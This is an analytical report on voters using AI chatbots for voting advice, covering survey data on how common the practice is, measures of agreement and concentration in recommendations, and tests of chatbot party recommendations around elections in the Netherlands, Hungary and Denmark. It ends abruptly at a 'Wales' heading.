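# Uniform voting advice from a few AI chatbots: the evidence, the effect on elections and the remedies

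## How voters came to ask chatbots for advice, and why uniform answers might matter

Since at least 2024, some voters have asked general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok when the polls open, what a candidate thinks about rent control, and sometimes how to vote. A few companies make the chatbots that most people use. If those chatbots give similar answers, many voters may in effect be getting advice from a single source.

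Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, had dozens of local contests on her 2026 primary ballot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a July report reprinted from The New York Times, she sent a photograph of the ballot to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first declined, as its training leads it to do with political questions. Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and Claude gave her voter guides and a description of every race. The top two candidates in the mayoral primary would advance to the general election, and Taylor was torn because she wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, from being one of them. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council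 member. Bass and Raman both advanced, eliminating Pratt.

Long ballots explain much of chatbots' appeal. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that American elections are frequent and cover many offices and measures, and that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use a voter guide. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat whom The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates were closest to his values. After narrowing the governor's race to two, he asked how to vote strategically between them, and he finished the whole ballot in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore took about an hour, compared with perhaps 20 hours of research the time before. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, has reservations about these tools but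 asks what the alternative is, since most voters will never spend hours in a county clerk's office.

### How many people ask

Surveys measure at least three habits: using a chatbot for anything at all, using one for information about an election, and asking one for help deciding how to vote. Far fewer people report the second habit than the first, and far fewer still report the third.

General use of chatbots is common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Use was uneven across products, with 44 percent of adults using ChatGPT and about a quarter using Gemini, while Claude and Grok were each used by a tenth or fewer.

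Election use is much rarer. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of adults used chatbots for this purpose, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey, 76 percent of those users wanted to know candidates' positions and 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted information about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

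Forty percent of 8 percent is about 3 percent of American adults, or roughly eight million people. That is the best current estimate of how many Americans seek help with the choice itself, but it is uncertain for several reasons. Only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, so the 40 percent has a margin of error of 5.7 points. "Suggestions about how to choose" could cover people who want a method for weighing candidates as well as those who want a name. Some people probably turned to an assistant in the last days before voting, after Pew had finished its interviews. The estimate also covers all adults, many of whom do not vote in midterms, so the share among voters could be different.

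Stanford Impact Labs gives a higher figure, citing recent surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. The top of that range matches a May poll of 1,892 registered voters. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 percent of them thought themselves likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That poll measured intention, and Pew's figure for actual use five months later was roughly half as high. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026) describes another May poll, in which 9 percent of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. For actual use in the United States in 2026, 8 or 9 percent looks like the safer figure.

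British figures are higher, though the samples differ. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, draws on a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had looked for information directly relevant to their electoral choice. The research paper behind it, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), says more cautiously that this share "may have" done so. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) reports a survey of 2,137 UK adults, of whom 20.3 percent used chatbots for political information. Only 4.5 percent had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for, while 14.1 percent were open to doing so in future. About 93 percent of this sample had used a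 chatbot at least once, which suggests that they were more familiar with the technology than the UK population as a whole.

For the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* reports that 7 percent of survey respondents used a chatbot to help them decide, rising to 13 percent among those aged 16 to 24. Seventy-one percent never used one for anything to do with the election. In *Don't ask AI for election advice*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked over 1,000 Dutch citizens how likely they were to consult an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. Seventy-seven percent thought it unlikely and 13 percent were undecided, so at most one in ten expected to do so.

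About 3 to 7 percent of people have asked a chatbot for help deciding how to vote, according to the available measurements. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, found 63 percent uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them pick a candidate in the midterms. The other 37 percent were at least somewhat comfortable, which is still many times the share who have tried it.

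Many more people come across AI-written election material in search results than through chatbots. Six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and 62 percent of the registered voters in the Caucus AI poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Polls that count chatbots and AI search together therefore report higher figures. A poll by the think tank Demos, reported by Local Government Lawyer, found that 20 percent of UK adults had used one or the other for information on the May 2026 elections. Reading a summary falls short of taking advice, however, and how many summaries people see depends on settings that Google can change overnight. Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links for many election queries while researchers were collecting data for States United's *AI and Elections*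 (2026), a study of how ChatGPT and Google answer voters' questions.

### Procedure, matching and merit

What people ask matters as much as how many ask. Some questions are about procedure, such as how to register, when the primary is or where to vote. Each has one right answer for a given address, and voters can check it because, as States United point out, the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. Uniform answers to these questions are desirable if they are correct, so every assistant should give every voter in Pennsylvania the same registration deadline.

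In a matching question, the voter wants the option that best fits their own values, so the right answer varies from one voter to the next. Chris Johnson of Atlanta, a registered Republican who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian. When it resisted, he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a longer exchange of this kind, in which Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Early on he wondered whether to go into his guiding principles, and ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could look into candidates by criteria he chose. He then explained that he usually votes for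 Republicans, except for those in the Make America Great Again movement, and later that he is on the left on immigration and refugees. Once a voter has stated criteria like these, a comparison of the candidates can come very close to a recommendation.

Questions of merit leave the voter's own views out. Is this candidate competent? Would this bond pay for what its backers promise? Taylor's first question, with nothing attached but a photograph, was a request for a verdict of this kind. Her question about the mayor mixed merit with matching. The aim of stopping Pratt was her own, but whether a vote for Bass or for Raman served it better depended on how other people would vote, and that has the same answer for everybody who shares the aim. (Had thousands of voters asked it and acted on one common reply, the reply would have changed the very race it described.)

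The worry about uniform advice concerns matching and merit, but some questions that sound procedural can also affect a voter's choice. An assistant asked "who is running for governor?" may leave names off the list, as States United often found, and so narrow the choice before the voter asks for any advice.

Matching and merit questions also come up with ballot measures, which have no candidates. A ballot measure is a proposed law, constitutional amendment, tax or bond issue that voters approve or reject directly. Depending on the place, legislators put it on the ballot or citizens do so by collecting signatures. Californians call most of theirs propositions, and Swiss voters decide several national ones in a typical year. The ballot prints no party label beside the question, and the legal text can run to many pages. Someone who has always voted for the same party may not know how to vote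 on a proposition about kidney dialysis clinics, like the ones Californians voted on in 2018, 2020 and 2022.

An older tool for matching voters to parties is the voting advice application, a website that compares a user's answers on a list of policy statements with the parties' positions and ranks the parties by a published formula. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education has run since 2002, usually has 38 statements. The parties supply their own positions, and the user marks each statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". For each statement, a party gets two points if its answer matches the user's, one if the answers are one step apart, and none if they are opposed. The user can also give a statement double weight. A party's score is its points divided by the maximum available, so with 38 unweighted statements, a party with 57 of the 76 possible points scores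 75 percent.

Anyone can redo that sum by hand, but a chatbot has no comparable formula to publish. It generates its answer from what it learned in training and any web pages it retrieves, and the parties have not approved the positions it attributes to them. However, Wahl-O-Mat is also a single source of voting advice with millions of users, so mass reliance on one source did not begin with chatbots.

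### The worry as an argument

Stated as an argument, the worry about uniform advice has four premises:

1. Many voters ask an assistant how to vote, or ask something close to it.
2. The answers are alike, whichever assistant a voter happens to use.
3. Voters follow the answers.
4. The answers differ systematically from what those same voters would have chosen without them.

Two separate conclusions are supposed to follow. The first is that vote totals shift, so that some candidate, party or side of a ballot measure gets more votes than it would have if nobody had consulted an assistant. This conclusion needs the fourth premise, because advice to vote the way people already planned to doesn't change the totals. It also depends on the assistants giving similar answers. If rival assistants moved voters in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out.

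The other conclusion is that the electorate loses independence. Voters are independent when you can't predict one person's mistake about the facts from another's. Suppose a town votes on a school bond. If ten residents look into it separately, some may overestimate the cost and others underestimate it, and many of those errors will offset one another in the vote count. The errors won't offset one another if all ten get the same wrong figure from an assistant. Several well-known arguments for trusting majorities depend on voters making independent mistakes.

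This second conclusion can hold even if the advice does not consistently lean in one direction. An assistant could favor the left in one race and the right in the next, so that no party gains over an election season, but in each race the people who relied on it would still be right or wrong together. Either conclusion can also be true without the other. A few thousand voters who follow slanted advice might decide a very close contest while the rest of a large electorate judges as independently as before. Or an assistant might recommend what most of its users would have picked anyway, which would hardly change the totals but would make a large block of votes depend on a single judgment.

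## What it means for advice to be the same

The second premise of the worry is that the answers are alike, which they can be in more than one way. Repeat consistency is how often one assistant gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Cross-assistant agreement is how often different assistants give the same answer to the same voter. Concentration is how heavily recommendations favor a few options even though the voters asking hold different views.

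Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can give different advice when asked the same question twice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested how often this happens by giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asking it twice to pick a party for each. Gemini named the same party both times for 85 percent of them. The changes in the other 15 percent largely cancelled out, so each party's share of the recommendations was practically identical in the two runs.

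Changing the language of a question can affect a chatbot's advice more than repeating the question does. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave several chatbots the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in all four languages on 98 percent of the referendums, while Mistral Large did so on half.

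### How the measures come apart

Suppose five parties are running and each is the best match for a fifth of the voters. Here is how four invented pairs of assistants would score:

| Pair of assistants | Repeat consistency | Cross-assistant agreement | Top party's share of each assistant's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both always name party A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
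| One always names A, the other always names B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both match every voter correctly | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Two assistants that always name party A agree with each other exactly as often as two that perfectly match each voter to a party. The two pairs differ only in how concentrated their advice is. If one assistant always names A and the other always names B, each one's advice is as concentrated as possible, but they never agree.

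Two assistants can agree often only if each has fairly high repeat consistency. If each draws its answers independently, their average agreement can't exceed the square root of the product of their repeat consistencies. For two assistants that each repeat themselves 85 percent of the time, the limit is 85 percent, so a pair that agreed 80 percent of the time would be close to interchangeable.

### Advice with and without the voter's views

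Unconditional advice is advice from an assistant that knows nothing about the voter's opinions. Mia Taylor asked Claude for it in her first question, which came with only a photograph of her ballot. Such advice is necessarily concentrated, because everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, apart from random variation. Barmettler also tested unconditional advice, by having chatbots answer yes or no without any information about a voter. Asked in German, Grok 4.20 chose no on 45 of the 48 referendums, at nearly the same rate for progressive proposals as for conservative ones, so a socialist and a nationalist relying on it would both have been told "no" almost every time.

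Conditional advice depends on the voter's stated views. It may be the more common kind in practice, because chatbots often gather information about a user's views before advising (Erikson 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*).

Two voters who state the same views and priorities should get the same conditional advice. If one party fits those views best, an assistant that names it to one voter and a rival to the other has misadvised the second. Wahl-O-Mat gives identical results for identical answers, and nobody criticizes it for that. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* describes an almost trivially easy case. Invented Americans described themselves to twelve models as, for example, "socially and economically liberal" and asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. All 700 recommendations matched the stated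 leaning, and there is nothing wrong with that perfect agreement.

The same experiment shows how much depends on the treatment of refusals. Gemini 3 Flash declined to answer 92 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 7 percent. Leave refusals out and the two agree completely. Count a refusal as an answer, and they can't have agreed in more than 15 percent of cases. (Gemini 3 Flash is also the model that advised all those Germans. Atkinson and Saproza's prompt told it to write one party name and nothing else.)

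The argument that the same views deserve the same answer weakens when several parties fit those views equally well. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) found that five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party when an invented voter stated left-leaning views, although other parties held the same positions. The models did not do so when they knew only the voter's sex and place of residence. Each recommendation might be defensible on its own, but if three parties tie, matching voters to parties by their views gives no reason for every assistant to choose the same one. The chosen party then gains votes to which its rivals had an equal claim.

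### What to compare the advice with

Researchers need a benchmark as well as agreement figures to tell whether assistants agree because they are right. The benchmark is an independent answer to what each voter should have been told or would have done.

One option is the published formula of a voting advice application such as Wahl-O-Mat. Anyone can check a public formula, but it is still one choice among many. Suppose a voter is three steps away from party P on taxes and zero steps away on immigration, and two steps away from party Q on both. Adding up the steps gives P a distance of 3 and Q a distance of 4, so P is the better match. Squaring the steps before adding them, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, gives P 9 and Q 8, so Q is the better match.

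Choices like this change the advice many real users get. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) recalculated results for actual users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch application, and found that a majority would have received different advice under another method of measuring distance. The choice of statements matters too. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) simulated 500,000 different sets of 36 statements with a random sample of Belgian voters, and many of the sets produced diverging advice. So when an assistant's advice differs from Wahl-O-Mat's, the assistant may be at fault, or it may have made a different and equally reasonable choice.

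Expert placements of parties avoid relying on the parties' descriptions of themselves. Atkinson and Saproza used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on issue scales. For each voter and party they calculated congruence, the closeness of the voter's policy views to the party's:

congruence = −Σ w · |x − z|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position, and w is how important the issue is to the voter. The sum runs over three issues: taxes against social services, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth. Positions go from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. A score of zero means complete agreement, and a three-point gap on an issue of maximum importance lowers the score by 15 points. Gemini picked the party with the highest score for 68 percent of voters. Its choice was closer to the voter's positions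 than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12 percent. Gemini did decently on these three issues, but voters care about dozens, as well as about leaders and records in office.

The remaining benchmark is what the voter would have done without the advice. Researchers can't observe this directly once a person has asked a chatbot, but they can use the votes of people who received no advice, or the intentions people state before they get any. This benchmark is a poor standard of correctness, since a badly informed voter may have been about to choose badly, but it is the only suitable one for measuring how advice changes vote totals.

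Tilt is an option's share of the recommendations minus the share of votes that the same people would otherwise have given it. Gemini recommended the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, to 29 percent of the sample, and just under 15 percent reported voting for it, so the tilt is about 14 points. The expert formula would have recommended the AfD to about 20 percent, so roughly five of those points would have appeared even if Gemini had applied the formula perfectly, because people don't vote on three issues alone. Atkinson and Saproza also note that some respondents may have hidden an AfD vote, which would make the true tilt smaller. The party won 20.8 percent in the election.

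### Two assistants and ten voters

An invented example shows how the measures work. Ten voters choose among three parties called Left, Center and Right. A published formula identifies the party that best matches each voter, and each voter said beforehand how they planned to vote.

| Voter | Best match | Planned vote | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
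| 2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 3 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 4 | Left | Center | Left | Left |
| 5 | Center | Center | Left | Left |
| 6 | Center | Left | Left | Left |
| 7 | Center | Center | Center | Center |
| 8 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 9 | Right | Right | Right | Left |
| 10 | Right | Left | Left | Center |

Raw agreement is the share of voters who get the same answer from both assistants. A and B differ only on voters 9 and 10, so their raw agreement is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.

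Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both assistants name Left so often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is raw agreement and e is the agreement to expect if each assistant kept its overall shares but handed out its recommendations at random. A names Left, Center and Right to 70, 10 and 20 percent of the voters, and B to 70, 20 and 10 percent. So e = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53, and κ = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.57. Zero would mean no more agreement than chance, and one would mean perfect agreement.

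Concentration can be measured by the effective number of recommended options, 1/Σs², where s is each option's share of the recommendations. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament. For A it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 1.85, and B's is the same. The voters' best matches, split 40, 30 and 30 percent, give 2.94. The assistants' advice is therefore about as varied as an even split between two parties, although the voters' best matches are split almost evenly among three.

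Kappa can mislead when recommendations are very concentrated. Suppose two assistants each name Left to nine voters and Right to one, but pick different voters for Right. Raw agreement is 80 percent, but chance agreement is 82 percent, so kappa is −0.11. A reader who saw only kappa might think the assistants had nothing in common, although both name Left to almost everybody. If both name Left to all ten, kappa is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The effective number can be nearly the same for very different distributions. It is 2.0 when two parties each get half the recommendations, and 1.98 when one party gets 70 percent and six others get 5 percent each. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), who use a related formula in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, read it together with the top option's share.

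Even in a toy example, the size of the distortion depends on the benchmark. Left gets 70 percent of the recommendations from both assistants, which is 20 points more than the 50 percent of votes it would have had and 30 points more than its share of the best matches.

None of these figures separates shared mistakes from shared correct answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, because they will both be right that often. Models have correlated errors when they are wrong together more often than chance would produce. Judged by the best matches, A is wrong about three of the ten voters and B about four. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong about roughly one voter in ten (0.3 × 0.4 = 12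 percent), but they are both wrong about three (voters 5, 6 and 10).

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split shared failure into two factors. The first is how often both assistants are wrong when at least one is, which is three times out of four in the example. The second is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is two times out of three. The product is one half, the share of cases with at least one wrong assistant in which both give the same wrong answer. The distinction matters in an election because assistants that name different wrong parties to the same voters advise them badly but don't direct all their votes to one party.

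Language models often make the same mistakes on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 older models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. A third is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are widely appealing, as a large, famous party might be in voting advice. Tieman and Markou instead use other models to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question. Questions that match voters to parties also have no answer key. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when models rated job applicants. They used human ratings as the standard but acknowledged that these are subjective.

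Correlated error also weakens an obvious precaution, which is to ask several chatbots. The voter sees only the verdicts, and as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, observe, a panel that is unanimously wrong looks just like one that is unanimously right. Take a yes-or-no question and three assistants that are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93 percent of the time. If they always err together, they are always unanimous and right only 70 percent of the time, so the second and third opinions add nothing. (Correlation between the voters themselves is a further matter, which bears on the jury theorem.)

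### Shared framing without a shared verdict

All these measures work only if the assistant names an option, but assistants often decline to and give a neutral summary instead. For example, before a county votes on a $200 million school bond, every assistant might give the same six sentences covering the cost, the effect on property tax, two arguments for and two against. There would be no recommendations from which to calculate a tilt, but every reader would still get the same facts in the same order, with the same omissions.

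*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, examined chatbots' answers to open-ended requests and found that single models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar answers, including long identical passages. But similar text is weak evidence of similar content. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent still passed the similarity threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* used. Two answers about the bond could leave out the same fact or different facts, however much of their wording they share.

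Comparing content directly would work better. A researcher could list, say, 20 relevant points from the official voter guide and both campaigns, then record which ones each assistant includes and which it puts first. If two summaries each contained six of the points, picked at random, they would share 1.8 on average. Sharing five would be far above chance, but it wouldn't prove much by itself, because some points, such as the cost of a bond, belong in any competent summary. It would be fairer to compare the chatbots' summaries with ones that several people wrote independently. If the people's summaries vary much more than the chatbots' do, the chatbots have narrowed what voters read.

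The choice of what to include can matter even when every sentence is accurate and balanced. Simulations by Walgrave and colleagues changed voters' results just by changing which statements they answered. A prose summary has no formula for turning its contents into a verdict, so its effect on the reader is harder to trace. Readers with different values may well vote in opposite ways after reading the same six sentences. But if those sentences leave out that the school district has yet to spend the money from its last bond, both supporters and opponents will decide without knowing it.

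## Which parties chatbots recommend in multi-party elections

Voting advice is easiest to test in countries with many parties, because a chatbot that favors a few of them will neglect many others. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers and journalists tested chatbots around elections in the Netherlands, Hungary, Denmark and Wales. They described invented voters and asked which party each should support. In the Dutch and Hungarian tests, each voter profile reflected the views of one party, so the testers knew which party the chatbot should recommend.

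### The Netherlands

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It used 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Fact check*. The chatbots had to pick the three parties that best fit each profile, as Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports. The accounts disagree about the total number of profiles, since Al Jazeera gives 1,500 but 200 for each of 15 parties would make 3,000. For comparison, the authority used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting advice applications.

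The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56 percent of cases, the party that came first was either the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25. The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often, as did the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals. Four others almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly: the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP, and DENK, which has many supporters with a migration background. Yet D66 went on to win the most votes in the election, just ahead of the PVV, and the CDA took 18 of the 150 seats.

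An assistant that matched every profile correctly would have named the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in only about 13 percent of cases, since those are two of the 15 parties the profiles came from. Even if the chatbots got all of those two parties' profiles right, they must have recommended the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA for about half of the other 13 parties' profiles. Perfect matching would also have made the effective number of recommended parties 15. With 30 and 25 percent of recommendations going to the top two, the actual number can't have been much above six, however evenly the chatbots spread the rest.

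The size of this tilt is harder to work out. Opinion polls gave the PVV 20 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA 16 percent, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). The authority gave every party the same number of profiles, although parties have different numbers of voters, so the two parties' 56 percent share of recommendations can't be compared directly with their combined 36 percent in the polls. Reweighting the profiles by the polls puts their share of recommendations between 56 and 68 percent, a tilt of 20 to 32 points. The lower figure assumes that the chatbots named the two parties as often to their own supporters as to everyone else, and the higher one assumes that they matched all of those supporters correctly. Both figures assume that people vote for the party they match best and that the chatbots misdirected supporters of each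 of the other 13 parties at the same rate. The range is therefore only a rough guide to what would have happened if every Dutch voter had asked a chatbot and followed its advice.

One of the four chatbots put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80 percent of cases. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other three must have averaged about half or less. All these figures measure how concentrated the advice was. They don't measure how often two chatbots gave the same voter the same answer, although advice this concentrated makes a fair amount of agreement likely.

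Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the chatbots had oversimplified Dutch politics by recommending one left-wing party to nearly everyone on the left and one right-wing party to nearly everyone on the right. He suggested that chatbots may fail to separate parties that agree on most but not all issues. Suppose a profile matches the Socialist Party on all 30 statements in a questionnaire and GroenLinks-PvdA on 25. A voting advice application counts the matches and ranks the Socialist Party first. A chatbot that responds to the answers' general political leaning may name the best-known party on the left instead. But fame can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

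### Hungary

Hungary's election of April 12, 2026 was a contest between Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and Péter Magyar's Tisza, an opposition party that had risen quickly since 2024. For its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the Berlin-based Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungarian about three weeks before the vote. The researchers used a draft questionnaire from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, to write five profiles, each with the exact positions of one of the five parties that had registered a national list. They gave each profile to both chatbots and asked either whom to vote for or what percentage of the views matched each party. They asked each question ten times per profile and chatbot, which produced 200 answers.

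The preliminary report covers the Fidesz and Tisza profiles. When the researchers asked whom to vote for, they got these results:

| Result in ten runs | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz profile: Fidesz named as the best fit | 5 | 10 |
| Tisza profile: Tisza named as the best fit | 0 | 1 |
| Tisza profile: Tisza mentioned at all | 2 | 7 |

Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match. DK was a small party unlikely to win the 5 percent of votes needed to enter parliament, so a Tisza supporter who took this advice would probably have wasted a vote. Other answers favored Momentum, which wasn't running. Only Gemini, when given the Fidesz profile, explicitly told the voter which party to choose. In the other answers, the chatbots analyzed the parties at length, sometimes after formally refusing to advise, and the table counts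 the party that this analysis favored.

The percentages were unstable. Given the same Fidesz profile twice, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25 to 35 percent in one answer and at 60 to 70 percent in another. It never gave Tisza a percentage, although it scored Fidesz and DK in 90 percent of its answers. Gemini scored Tisza in 90 percent of its answers but ranked parties poorly, often putting those with very different programs at the same distance from the voter.

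A chatbot can vary its answers and still consistently leave out a party. Suppose an assistant responds to voters with Tisza's views by recommending DK 50 percent of the time, Momentum 30 percent and Fidesz 20 percent. A voter who asks twice will get the same answer only 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). But if 10,000 such voters ask, DK will get about 5,000 recommendations, give or take 100, and Tisza will get none. The randomness in single answers averages out over a large electorate, but the bias doesn't. Atkinson and Saproza found a milder version of this pattern when they ran their German voters through Gemini twice.

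Uniform advice can still push an election in one direction when a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, because only the average of its answers affects the vote totals. Someone who asks once has no way of knowing that the average leaves out a major party.

Ten runs are a small sample. If ChatGPT actually named Tisza 25 percent of the time, it would still miss ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. Gemini's gap between the two profiles, ten out of ten against one out of ten, is much too wide to put down to luck. The full study, which Liberties published in July, covers all five profiles, and Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that both chatbots often failed to pick the right party even though the profiles matched party positions exactly. According to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, a news report on that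 study, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 percent of cases. The preliminary report gives 100 percent, a difference of one answer in ten runs. A bigger limitation is that all ten runs used the same profile, so they measure how much a chatbot's answers vary but test only one voter.

Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, according to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute. ChatGPT had left out the party that most voters chose. Simon does not claim that the advice affected the result, and Liberties saw no indication that the bias was deliberate.

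Tisza also appeared among the web pages that chatbots use. MJRC's *AI Information Map*, a study of the sources behind ten assistants' answers about Hungary, found that Tisza's own website supplied 3.4 percent of the citations when researchers asked in Hungarian about politics, making it one of the five leading sources. Sources differed greatly between products. EU institutions and Reuters supplied nearly a third of ChatGPT's citations, while Gemini most often cited Google's own properties and a Hungarian business site. MJRC did not ask for voting advice, and its figures for Tisza pool all ten assistants. Still, the two products in the Liberties test both neglected Tisza even though they relied on rather different sources.

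A smaller Hungarian test found clearer disagreement between assistants, with some confirming party claims that others corrected. A few days before the election, the fact-checking site Lakmusz asked four chatbots loaded questions, such as whom to vote for if one didn't want Brussels to take away extra pension payments. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot repeated none of the inaccurate claims from Fidesz's campaign, while Gemini reinforced the errors in half of its answers and Grok repeated false or misleading claims in five out of eight. With Tisza's campaign claims, Copilot made errors in five answers and the other three chatbots made one mistake each.

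### Denmark

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues ran two experiments on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. *Researchers*, a university news article about their research brief, describes both. In the first, the models responded to the policy statements that candidates answer in the candidate tests, Denmark's counterpart to Wahl-O-Mat. Their answers placed all of them in the center or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

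In the second experiment, the researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. Several Danish prime ministers have come from Venstre, which is one of the country's oldest parties.

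Comparing the two experiments helps to separate a model's own leanings from its advice. The extra recommendations went to a party on the far left, one in the center and one on the free-market right. If the models had steered voters toward the parties they themselves resembled, the Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained most. The actual pattern looks more like the Dutch result, in which one party took most of the voters in its part of the spectrum. Liberal Alliance competes for right-leaning voters with all three of the parties that some models never put first.

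Studies of chatbots' own political opinions are weak evidence about which parties they recommend. Barmettler found that 19 leading models agreed with each other on 92.3 percent of the questions in Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, a higher rate than among politicians of the same party. Those models could still recommend different parties to the same conservative voter, or match left-wing and right-wing voters to suitable parties equally accurately.

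The Danish profiles were also more varied than the Hungarian ones, because candidates of the same party disagree with each other on some statements. However, candidates probably have more consistent opinions than most of their voters, which should make them easier to match. The researchers gave the models no background information, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

### Wales

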